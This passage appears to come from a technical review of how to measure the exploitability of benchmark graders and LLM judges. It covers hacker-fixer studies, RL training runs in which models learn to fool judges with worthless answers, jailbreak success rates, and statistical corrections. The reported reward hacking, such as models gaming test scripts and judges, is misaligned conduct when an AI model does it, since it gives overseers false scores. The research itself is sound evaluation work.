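| Tasks with at least one pass in three honest attempts | 84.4% | 74.0% |

These graders are test scripts, so the variation comes mainly from the attacker. If every task had shared the original 39.2% success rate, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 78% of tasks. It did so on only 55.8%, so it succeeded often on some tasks and rarely on others.

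After the repairs, the figure in the first row fell by 57% and the figure in the second by 46%. The reductions differ because some tasks became harder to break but could still be broken. Among tasks broken at least once, about 70% of attacks worked before the repairs and about 55% afterwards. A developer worried about the score of a single run would use the first row. The second is more relevant to someone who expects determined attackers, though three attempts is a low limit for them.

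All the attack figures count every pass, including those where the model was told to cheat but solved the task properly. An LLM judge marked 10.0% of the passing attacks as legitimate solutions, and Zhong and colleagues report that the results without them are qualitatively similar. If legitimate solutions made up a tenth of the passes both before and after the repairs, removing them would change the first row's figures from 39.2% and 16.7% to 35.3% and 15.0%. But a good repair blocks exploits and lets real solutions through, so legitimate solutions probably make up a larger share of the passes that remain, and the true exploit rate after the repairs may be below 15%. Removing legitimate solutions matters even more when counting broken tasks, because one such solution is enough for a safe task to be counted as broken.

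The cycle ends after three failed attacks in a row, when the method labels the task robust against the current hacker. Relying on failures this way is risky because, if attempts were independent, an attack with a 20% success rate would fail three times in a row about half the time. The hacker learns from its failed attempts, which helps, but it still can't find exploits beyond its ability. In one KernelBench experiment, where the hacker couldn't read the grading code and fixers didn't share repairs, the method labelled the grader robust after two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still beat that grader in 20% of unhinted attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat it in 61%, the same rate as with no repairs.

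With the full method, successful attacks on the same KernelBench task dropped to zero for both of the stronger models. Zhong and colleagues made 49 attacks without hints for each model, so the 95% upper bound on each model's average success rate is about 6%. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro try 15 published strategies about nine times each. All of those attacks failed, but with so few trials per strategy, the 95% upper bound on any one strategy's success rate is about 28%.

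An exploit rate of zero can also come from a grader that rejects everything. In the KernelBench experiment, a fixed reference solution replaced the solver, and it didn't use a common programming tool that most honest solutions needed. The final grader blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution. When a further step relaxed two of the checks, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed. Audits of LLM judges face the same problem, because a judge that rejects almost everything will also have a low exploit rate.

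### Training as a test of whether frequency matters

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model in training can act as an attacker with tens of thousands of attempts, even though nobody has asked it to cheat. If one success were all that mattered, the model would eventually learn to exploit every flaw in the grader, whereas if frequency matters, it should learn to exploit only some of them.

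Training did find a flaw in Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone, where an agent learned to fool the grader. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that uses exact matching wherever it can and calls an LLM judge only for flexible content such as the text of a message. It also includes checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled trajectories, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a grader that relied on an LLM judge alone.

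A figure like 99% describes only the trajectories it was measured on. It doesn't limit what a model can do once training rewards it for finding the exceptions. The Gaia2 case shows that a model can learn to exploit a grader during training, but it provides little evidence of how often the grader must be fooled before that happens.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers then watched for 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier work had shown to fool judges, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct.

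Before training, they measured two quantities for each kind. The false-pass rate is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts a typical example. The propensity is how often the model produces that kind of answer. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which Lyu and colleagues call exposure, is

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-pass rate

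In one run, the model claimed authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. Only 0.6% of the time, the model asserted that its answer was correct without showing any working. The judge accepted that on 90% of problems, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge was more easily fooled by the unsupported assertion.

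Without added examples, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore mixed examples of each kind into an earlier stage of training, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated these rates across three versions of the model so that each kind was used at every rate.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four judges on both hard and easy problems, nine tested the three others on hard problems, and three used a model with no planted examples. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited when its share of undeserved passes rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks, which happened in 12 runs. They recorded their predictions before ten more runs. Four of these blocked one flaw with a rule, and six planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two ingredients.

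| Basis of the prediction | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with one flaw blocked (4) | Runs with two planted flaws (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 correct | 3 correct | 6 correct |
| False-pass rate alone | 6 correct | 0 correct | 2 correct |
| Propensity alone | 2 correct | 2 correct | 4 correct |

The last two columns are biased against the single measures, because the researchers picked many of those cases to make the measures fail. The first column is a better guide to ordinary performance, though its 12 runs started from only three versions of the model. In five of those runs, the first flaw the model exploited had neither the highest false-pass rate nor the highest propensity.

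A flaw's existence alone was a poor predictor of whether a model would exploit it. The judge xVerify accepted no worthless answer on more than 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. If a model gave such an answer 4% of the time, it would collect about 12 undeserved rewards over a full run of 300 steps and 76,800 answers. An any-of-k rate over that many attempts would be close to 100%. But the flaws that models exploited first in the main runs had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation set in, so a dozen successes had no visible effect.

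A judge's general accuracy did not predict how exploitable it was either. Of two related judges, the one that graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%) also accepted worthless answers far more often. Models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one.

How much a success matters also depends on what else earns a reward. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a boost of

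√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On hard problems, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers early in training, which makes the boost nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the boost was about 0.7. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, even though some flaws had much higher exposures on easy ones, up to 9.4. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

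An exploit becomes more common during training only if the judge passes it more often than the model's other answers. In one of the runs with a blocked flaw, the judge accepted the predicted exploit on 30% of problems and the model's ordinary answers 26% of the time. That advantage was too small for the exploit to spread, and a different one became dominant. A human attacker with unlimited retries, by contrast, can succeed with any p above zero.

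Exposure predicts only which flaw a model exploits first. In three of the six runs with two planted flaws, the second flaw later replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. Once nearly all of the model's answers are exploits, which flaw prevails depends on the false-pass rate. A developer who blocks only the first flaw may therefore soon see the model exploit another. In two runs where the researchers blocked the flaw that had originally taken over, a new one took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

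The false-pass rate in this study is close to a mean exploit rate, measured with one trial on each of 471 items. Five of the seven judges ran at temperature zero, where a 60% rate mostly means that the judge always accepts the answer on 60% of problems. A judge that accepted it 60% of the time on every problem would give the same number of undeserved rewards on average, so repeating trials on each item tells an auditor little about whether a model will find the flaw during training. Repeats would help if there were few training problems and the model saw each one many times.

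The evidence comes from one small model, short runs and 14 kinds of worthless answer that the researchers already knew about. Larger models may find others. The planted examples also made the flaws far more common than they would naturally be, and the three runs without them showed no exploitation.

No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but that may not be a safe limit for longer runs. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure, and a fitted formula gives about 280 steps for an exposure of 1, which is nearly the whole of a 300-step run. In a run ten times as long, a flaw with a tenth of that exposure might have time to take hold, if the judge passed it more often than it passed the model's honest attempts.

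## Checks against human labels and controls

The any-of-k rate is a lower bound on the exploitable share only if every recorded success is real. Suppose an exploit has no effect at all, but each trial has a 3% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success in five independent trials is

1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

An auditor would then report that a useless exploit worked on about 14% of items. The figure rises to 26% with ten trials and 95% with 100. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers, it would count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 tries each.

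Running more trials per item keeps adding items with false successes, even after nearly every exploitable item has a real one. Suppose an exploit works half the time on 10 of 100 items and never on the other 90, and every failed trial has a 3% chance of being recorded as a success. One trial per item produces about eight recorded successes, five of them real. With five trials per item, about 22 items have a recorded success, but fewer than ten of them have a real one, so the any-of-5 rate is about 22% when only 10% of items are exploitable.

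When an exploit targets the judge itself, a control arm shows how many passes would have happened without the exploit. Researchers usually check a judge used only for measurement by comparing its labels with human ones.

### Control arms when the judge is the target

Suppose an auditor takes 100 worthless submissions, makes a second version of each that contains an exploit, and has the judge grade every version five times. The judge passes 3% of the plain versions by luck. The exploit raises the chance of a pass to 50% on 20 items and does nothing on the other 80. On average, the auditor would see these results:

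| | With exploit | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that pass | 12.4% | 3.0% | 9.4 points |
| Items with at least one pass in five trials | 31% | 14% | 17 points |

The exploit adds 9.4 points to an average official run. For new items of the same kind, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points.

Neither any-of-5 rate gives the share of items on which the exploit works, which is 20%. The 31% is too high because it includes lucky passes. The 17-point difference is too low because some of the 20 exploitable items would have passed by luck anyway. Dividing the difference by the share of control items that never passed comes closer:

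(0.307 − 0.141) / (1 − 0.141) = 19%

This has the same form as the earlier threshold bound, but uses a measured control rate instead of an assumed one. It works if lucky passes are as likely on the exploitable items as on the rest.

Both arms need the same number of trials. If the judge graded the control submissions only once, their rate would be 3%, and the auditor would credit the exploit with 28 of the 31 points. Nguyen and colleagues give the same advice for jailbreaks. If an attack gets five answers per request, the researcher should also send the unchanged request five times. Wanjura and colleagues' paper-grading experiment had such a control.

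The control text should match the exploit text in everything except the exploit itself. In a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, padding answers without adding information raised the average rating from two small judges by about 0.2 points out of ten and lowered a third judge's by 0.28. If an exploit adds a paragraph, an auditor could therefore add a neutral paragraph of the same length to the control.

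Using stored submissions known to be worthless also excludes legitimate solutions, which made up about a tenth of the passing attacks in the hacker-fixer study.

A control arm gives more evidence about the whole set of items than about any one of them. Suppose the judge scores an item five times with the exploit and five times without it. One pass with the exploit and none without it is weak evidence that the exploit works, because a single chance pass would fall in the exploit arm half the time. Five passes with the exploit and none without it is much stronger evidence. If the exploit did nothing, five passes in ten trials would all fall in the exploit arm only once in 252 times.

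### Harmless answers counted as successful attacks

Nguyen and colleagues show how false successes accumulate when a judge scores the answers. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without a jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of their three evaluation methods found a success. They then collected 100 answers per request and counted the requests with at least one success.

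| Evaluation method | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge that rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | 42% |

The 42% is only a rough guide because the researcher had no written criteria. The answers without a refusal phrase included incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the same phrase check gave a success rate of 96%, while the Qwen3 judge gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers, and in 31 of them the model had just translated the request back into English.

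*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger human check. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other safety judges.

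Many judges did little better than guessing on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. When the requests contained no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled about 45% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless didn't help much. Among the Llama model's answers, another judge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

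These figures describe difficult cases, because the screening had already removed the obvious refusals, which most judges label correctly. Accuracy on all the answers would be higher. But the flagged answers determine an attack's success rate, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal.

The paper is inconsistent about how many flagged answers were really harmful. It gives counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which would make 22% harmful, but the percentages printed beside them are the other way round. The counts are more plausible because the paper also reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the screening judge's flags were false alarms.

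Schwinn and colleagues correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also label harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Its long search gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer. Another attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, so it may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly flags.

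Multiplying an any-of-k rate by the judge's precision can overcorrect it, because precision is measured per answer and the rate per request. If a request has three flagged answers, each with a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 87.5% if the errors are independent. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had two people grade 400 flagged answers and corrected the rate per request. They found that false alarms often inflated the rate less under repeated sampling than with a single answer, because most successful requests had several harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues likewise recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. This helps less if the judge consistently misclassifies answers to a request, since all the flags may then come from the same mistake.

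Human reading can restore the lower bound. For each request that the judge counts as a success, a person reads the flagged answers until they find a harmful one, and the auditor counts only the confirmed requests. Any harmful answers that the judge missed can only raise the true share. If the judge flags one answer on each of 60 requests, the person reads 60 answers, even if the attack generated thousands.

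### How far the rate moves when only the judge changes

Gao's comparison of four judges on the same 596 answers shows how large the effect is. By human majority vote, 45% of the answers were harmful. In the table, sensitivity (which Gao calls recall) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. The last three columns are calculated from Gao's figures.

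| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers flagged | Flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 3% | 3% |

The reported success rate would range from 3% to 53% on the same answers. Multiplying by precision brings the classifier's rate close to the human figure, but it leaves the other three judges' rates too low or makes them worse. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that a judge missed. Gao recognises this limit and recommends that papers report both precision and recall.

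The comparison favours the classifier, because its developers built this set of answers to validate it. The other three are small general models that Gao used with a single untuned prompt, so part of their low sensitivity may come from the prompt's wording. The classifier was 90% accurate on this set, but only 45% and 58% accurate on the screened answers that Schwinn and colleagues used. A judge's error rates depend on the answers being judged, so an auditor can't simply copy them from another paper.

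### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Precision also changes with the true success rate. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones. If half the answers are harmful, its precision is 90%. If a defence cuts the harmful share to 5%, the judge flags 14% of answers, and its precision falls to about a third. Estimating the true rate by multiplying 14% by the old precision gives 12.6%, which is two and a half times too high.

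Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that a judge's flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

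Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 answers. People have also labelled 200 other answers, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, and the judge was right about 90 of each. The corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 12.5%

Of the 20 points observed, 8.75 are false alarms and 11.25 are real successes, and the judge missed another 1.25 points.

Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, runs from about 4% to 19%. An interval that treats every label from the judge as correct runs from 18% to 23% and misses the corrected rate. Collecting more answers for the judge to label would barely narrow the corrected interval, because about four-fifths of its variance comes from having only 100 human-labelled harmless answers. Under their rule for dividing the human labelling, people would label about four harmless answers for every harmful one here.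 With the same total of 200 human-labelled answers, that would shorten the interval from about 15 points to 13.

The formula corrects the rate for single trials, but to correct an any-of-k rate, the auditor needs the error rates of the whole procedure. If a judge's errors are independent, 97% specificity on one answer falls to 86% on a request with five harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the full process, including how it selects and combines answers.

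The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to just over 1, because the denominator is close to zero. For Gao's weakest judge, the denominator is about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 19 points. For the classifier, the same error moves it by only 1.2 points. Too few labels can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for items that don't exist in a catalogue, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

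### When the judge's errors change between conditions

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to decide from coding agents' logs whether an agent had tried to find or recall an existing solution instead of writing its own, and whether that had helped. The judges disagreed about whether the agent had tried on 1.8% to 17.1% of runs, depending on the agent, benchmark and instructions, and about whether it had helped on up to 25.1%. They disagreed about whether it had helped most often when the agent had no network access, partly because they had to decide whether the agent was reproducing code from memory.

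The researchers took the majority verdict and checked it by hand on 400 runs of one agent, 100 in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Success according to people | Success according to the panel | Success according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, network on | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Standard instructions, network off | 24% | 30% | 12% |
| Told to work independently, network on | 33% | 10% | 10% |
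| Told to work independently, network off | 11% | 6% | 3% |

The two rates in the second row are similar because the panel's false alarms and misses largely cancelled out. People confirmed only 12 of the panel's 30 successes, and the panel missed 12 of the 24 that people found. In the third row, the panel had no false alarms but missed 23 of 33 successes. With the network on, the instruction to work independently cut successful shortcuts by 81 points according to the panel's verdicts, but by 55 according to the human labels.

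The researchers favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole benchmark. Two people divided the tasks between them, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Even so, the check suggests that the panel's errors depended heavily on what the agent had been doing.

Correcting the rate in one condition with error rates measured in another can make the estimate less accurate. With standard instructions and the network on, the panel's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 58%. Applying those figures to the 10% in the third row gives a corrected rate below −50%, while people found 33%. The specificity was estimated from only 12 runs, but more runs in that condition wouldn't make the estimate valid for the other condition.

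Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the better model lower and gave an interval that excluded the true difference. An auditor who uses a judge to compare attacks, or a model before and after a repair, therefore needs some human labels from each side of the comparison.

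### Random error and shared bias

Repeating the judge helps only with random errors, though it seems cheaper than paying people to label answers. Suppose two judges each mislabel 3% of harmless answers. The first has a 3% chance of mislabeling any answer each time it judges it, while the second mislabels the same 3% of answers every time. The table gives the share of stored answers that each judge would wrongly call harmful after five verdicts.

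| Rule | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 3% | 3% |
| At least one of five | 14% | 3% |
| Majority of five | 0.03% | 3% |
| All five | almost 0% | 3% |

More verdicts on an answer give a better estimate of how often the judge flags it, but that rate may be a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful. If a judge flags a harmless answer 60% of the time, the majority of 25 verdicts is wrong 85% of the time. The all-of-k rule that Monteuuis and colleagues propose likewise filters out false alarms that occur by chance but keeps those the judge repeats consistently.

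Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found several types of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, these rates would be about the same.

Human labels also need a clear definition. The labellers in that study counted an answer as harmful if it showed willingness to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge told to look for usable instructions would disagree with them on such answers even if it made no mistakes, and a correction based on their labels would estimate how often answers show willingness to comply rather than how often they give usable instructions.

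An auditor with human labels can find out whether the judge's errors are mostly random or systematic by having it grade each labelled answer five times. Mistakes that appear in one or two of the five verdicts will mostly disappear under a majority vote. If the same mistake appears in all five, the auditor needs different grading instructions, a different judge or a correction based on the labels.

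## Deterministic graders and when one trial is enough

If the submission and its environment stay fixed and the grader always gives the same verdict on the same input, then p for each item is either 0 or 1. One trial settles the item, and repeating it wastes money. The mean exploit rate, the any-of-k rate, the all-of-k rate and the share of items with p above zero are therefore all equal. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items, and testing every item removes it.

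BenchJack's scripts against rule-based flaws come close to the deterministic case, in which one trial is enough. An LLM judge can also meet this condition. The judge that Monteuuis and colleagues ran on their own machines at temperature zero gave the same rate with one verdict as with ten. Hosted judges may not meet it, since several have changed their verdicts at temperature zero.

When the tasks are public and the grader is deterministic, an attacker can also practice in advance and save the submissions that pass, so the any-of-k rate is a score the attacker can actually get. In the hacker-fixer study, 39.2% of attacks on the original test scripts passed, but 55.8% of tasks had at least one pass in three attacks. If those scripts always repeat their verdicts, an attacker could submit the saved passes and score 55.8% in one official run. Against a judge that passes each saved submission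 half the time, the same submissions would score about 28%.

### What breaks the condition

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Flaky failures make up a smaller share of all test runs.

The test suites behind coding benchmarks can be much steadier. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 1,929 stored evaluations from SWE-bench Verified, each with a patch (a code change) that an agent had written and a test suite had graded. They graded each patch three more times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one, to see whether a slow machine would change the result. Only two patches got mixed verdicts across the three four-processor runs, and they were also the only two for which the slower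 machine changed the majority verdict.

More verdicts had changed since the original grading. On 23 evaluations, all six new runs agreed with one another but not with the archive. Seven of these disagreements followed a revision to the list of required tests. Nine involved evaluations that needed a web address the isolated machines couldn't reach. The last seven had no known cause and disappeared when the researchers ran the evaluations on a second computer. Rebuilding the software images that hold the test environment changed 16 majority verdicts. An auditor who repeated the test suite three times in one afternoon would therefore have found 2 unstable verdicts and missed roughly ten times as many that depended on the date or the machine.

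A hosted judge can drift if the provider updates the model without changing its name. Trials run back to back all reach the same version, so they can't reveal an update. Requesting a dated version of the model helps, and so does regrading the same small set of old submissions before each audit.

A grader can also alter the thing it grades. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, where agents serve simulated users by making changes to a database. To compute the correct result, the benchmark's reward function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. The first score is correct, but Chen's own software scored each episode a second time, which compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying 4,320 episodes from a clean database cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked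 first. The benchmark's own runner scores each episode only once, so its published scores are unaffected.

Calling a grader again on a used environment doesn't repeat the first grading. Chen recommends checking that two calls give the same verdict and leave the same state behind, and that the order of scoring episodes doesn't affect the results.

### Agents that write a new submission each time

A deterministic grader doesn't help much if the submission changes between trials. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands) and at two temperatures, zero and the recommended one. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 attempts in total, and used test suites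 to decide which attempts succeeded.

The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
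| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Temperature zero never reduced the spread. The spread looks slightly larger in four of the six rows, but a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so those increases could be chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 to 15 points, so an auditor who chooses it for steadier results may be measuring a much weaker attacker.

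Most of the variation is not visible in the totals. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, the any-of-5 rate was 52.9% and the all-of-5 rate was 15.5%, so five attempts would be expected to include both a pass and a failure on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, that share was 27%. When Ding and colleagues re-graded unchanged patches from the same benchmark, about 0.1% gave mixed results in three runs. The two studies used different agents and numbers of runs, but the gap is so wide that nearly all the variation must come from the agents rather than the tests.

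Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation between runs to small differences early in each attempt. At temperature zero, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs on nano-agent had diverged by the 56th token. In one pair of Qwen runs, the first 93 tokens matched, and then one run wrote "search" where the other wrote "check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Such differences have little chance to grow when a judge writes a short verdict, but an agent acts on its own earlier output over many steps.

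A smaller check on a harder benchmark gave similar results. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that repeated baseline runs on SWE-bench Pro had matching outcomes on 84%, 80% and 88% of tasks for three models. The paper calls the matching tasks' outcomes deterministic, which is too strong, since a task with p = 0.5 also gives matching outcomes half the time.

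To compare two agents on the same tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each one needs as

runs ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. The same sum applies to an auditor who has a model attack a benchmark before and after a repair. It covers only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

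An auditor should save every submission and re-grade it to test whether the grader is deterministic. Measuring how often the attacker succeeds requires fresh attempts. Once a deterministic grader has passed a saved exploit, that exploit needs no further trials on the same item.

### A cheap test of determinism

An auditor can check a grader by grading a sample of stored submissions twice and counting the disagreements. If 100 independent items produce none, the 95% upper bound on the average chance of disagreement is

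1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%

This holds only if the items are independent. In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues graded 59 accepted patches with the network switched off, and all of them still passed. If the patches count as independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is just under 5%. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11%.

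One trial per item is enough to estimate a mean exploit rate if two gradings of the same item disagree at most 3% of the time on average. Two gradings of an item with exploit rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) across items is at most 1.5%. With 100 items, trial noise therefore contributes at most about 1.2 percentage points to the standard error, while the choice of items contributes up to 5 points.

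A disagreement rate of about 3% between two gradings isn't low enough to support a list of exploitable items, because the grader could still be giving 50/50 verdicts on 6% of them. It also doesn't rule out rare successes. If every item had a 1.5% chance of success per trial, two gradings would disagree just under 3% of the time, yet an attacker with 50 tries per item would succeed at least once on 53% of items. An auditor worried about retries therefore has to run many trials even when two gradings disagree this rarely.

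If some pairs disagree, the auditor can use the number of disagreements to work out how much repetition would help, as with Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, also used pairs of calls to decide whether voting was worthwhile. A small Qwen model answered 8,192 yes-or-no questions twice at a temperature of 0.2, and only 51 questions got one right answer and one wrong answer. From those counts, Liu calculated that taking the majority of five answers could raise accuracy by at most 0.43 percentage points. The measured change was −0.03 points. The model had been wrong both times on 1,272 questions, and voting can correct few of those.

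The sample should include the exploits, since a judge that grades ordinary answers consistently may grade an exploit inconsistently. The second grading should run on another day, in a fresh environment and, if possible, on another machine, because Ding and colleagues found most of their changes that way.

Cached responses can invalidate the test. Suppose a judge passes each exploit with probability 0.4. Two fresh gradings would disagree 48% of the time, so the test would reveal the judge's randomness within a few items. If the service stores the first reply and reuses it, the gradings never disagree, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the chance of disagreement is below 3%. Liu demonstrated the effect on 128 mathematics problems by copying each answer three times. The first two answers always agreed, so the method predicted that voting would change nothing, and this prediction was off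 by as much as 0.78 percentage points.

Only a cache of whole replies does this, and it may be in the auditor's own evaluation software or with the provider. Many providers instead store their processing of a long prompt to save time but still generate a new reply, which leaves the sampling noise intact. Adding a random reference number to each request gets around a reply cache that looks for exact matches, but it also changes the prompt slightly, so any disagreement might come from the new wording. Switching the cache off is better where that's possible.

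### What majority voting does

Some developers try to make a judge more dependable by calling it several times and taking the majority verdict. If each call passes a submission with probability p, a majority of three passes it with probability

3p² − 2p³

The table gives the results for larger votes too.

| One call | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 50% | 78% | 97% |
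| Majority of 5 | 0.9% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| Majority of 25 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

Voting pushes p away from one half, towards 0 or 1. This makes the judge more repeatable, but exploits that already worked more than half the time now work even more often. If half the items have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.7, the mean exploit rate is 50% with one call or any odd number of votes.

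Voting helps against weak exploits when attackers can retry. If an exploit fools a single call with probability p = 0.1, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time against a single call, but only 8% against a majority vote of five. With p = 0.3, the success rate falls only from 97% to 83%, though each verdict still takes five calls instead of one. These figures assume independent calls.

If the real grader takes a majority of five, one trial in an audit is one complete vote.

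Measured gains in accuracy from voting are mostly small. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared judges with human labels on whether a model's work met a stated requirement. Voting improved accuracy, more so for long coding logs than for research reports, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, found that taking the majority of three calls on identical inputs changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier had a better result with two of their judges, where the majority of three runs was more accurate than the best single run.

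A panel of different judges provides less independent evidence than its number of votes suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate frontier judges the correlation was 0.56, and ten judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than two independent ones. An exploit that fools one of them is likely to fool several others.

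### Repeatable graders that are easy to fool

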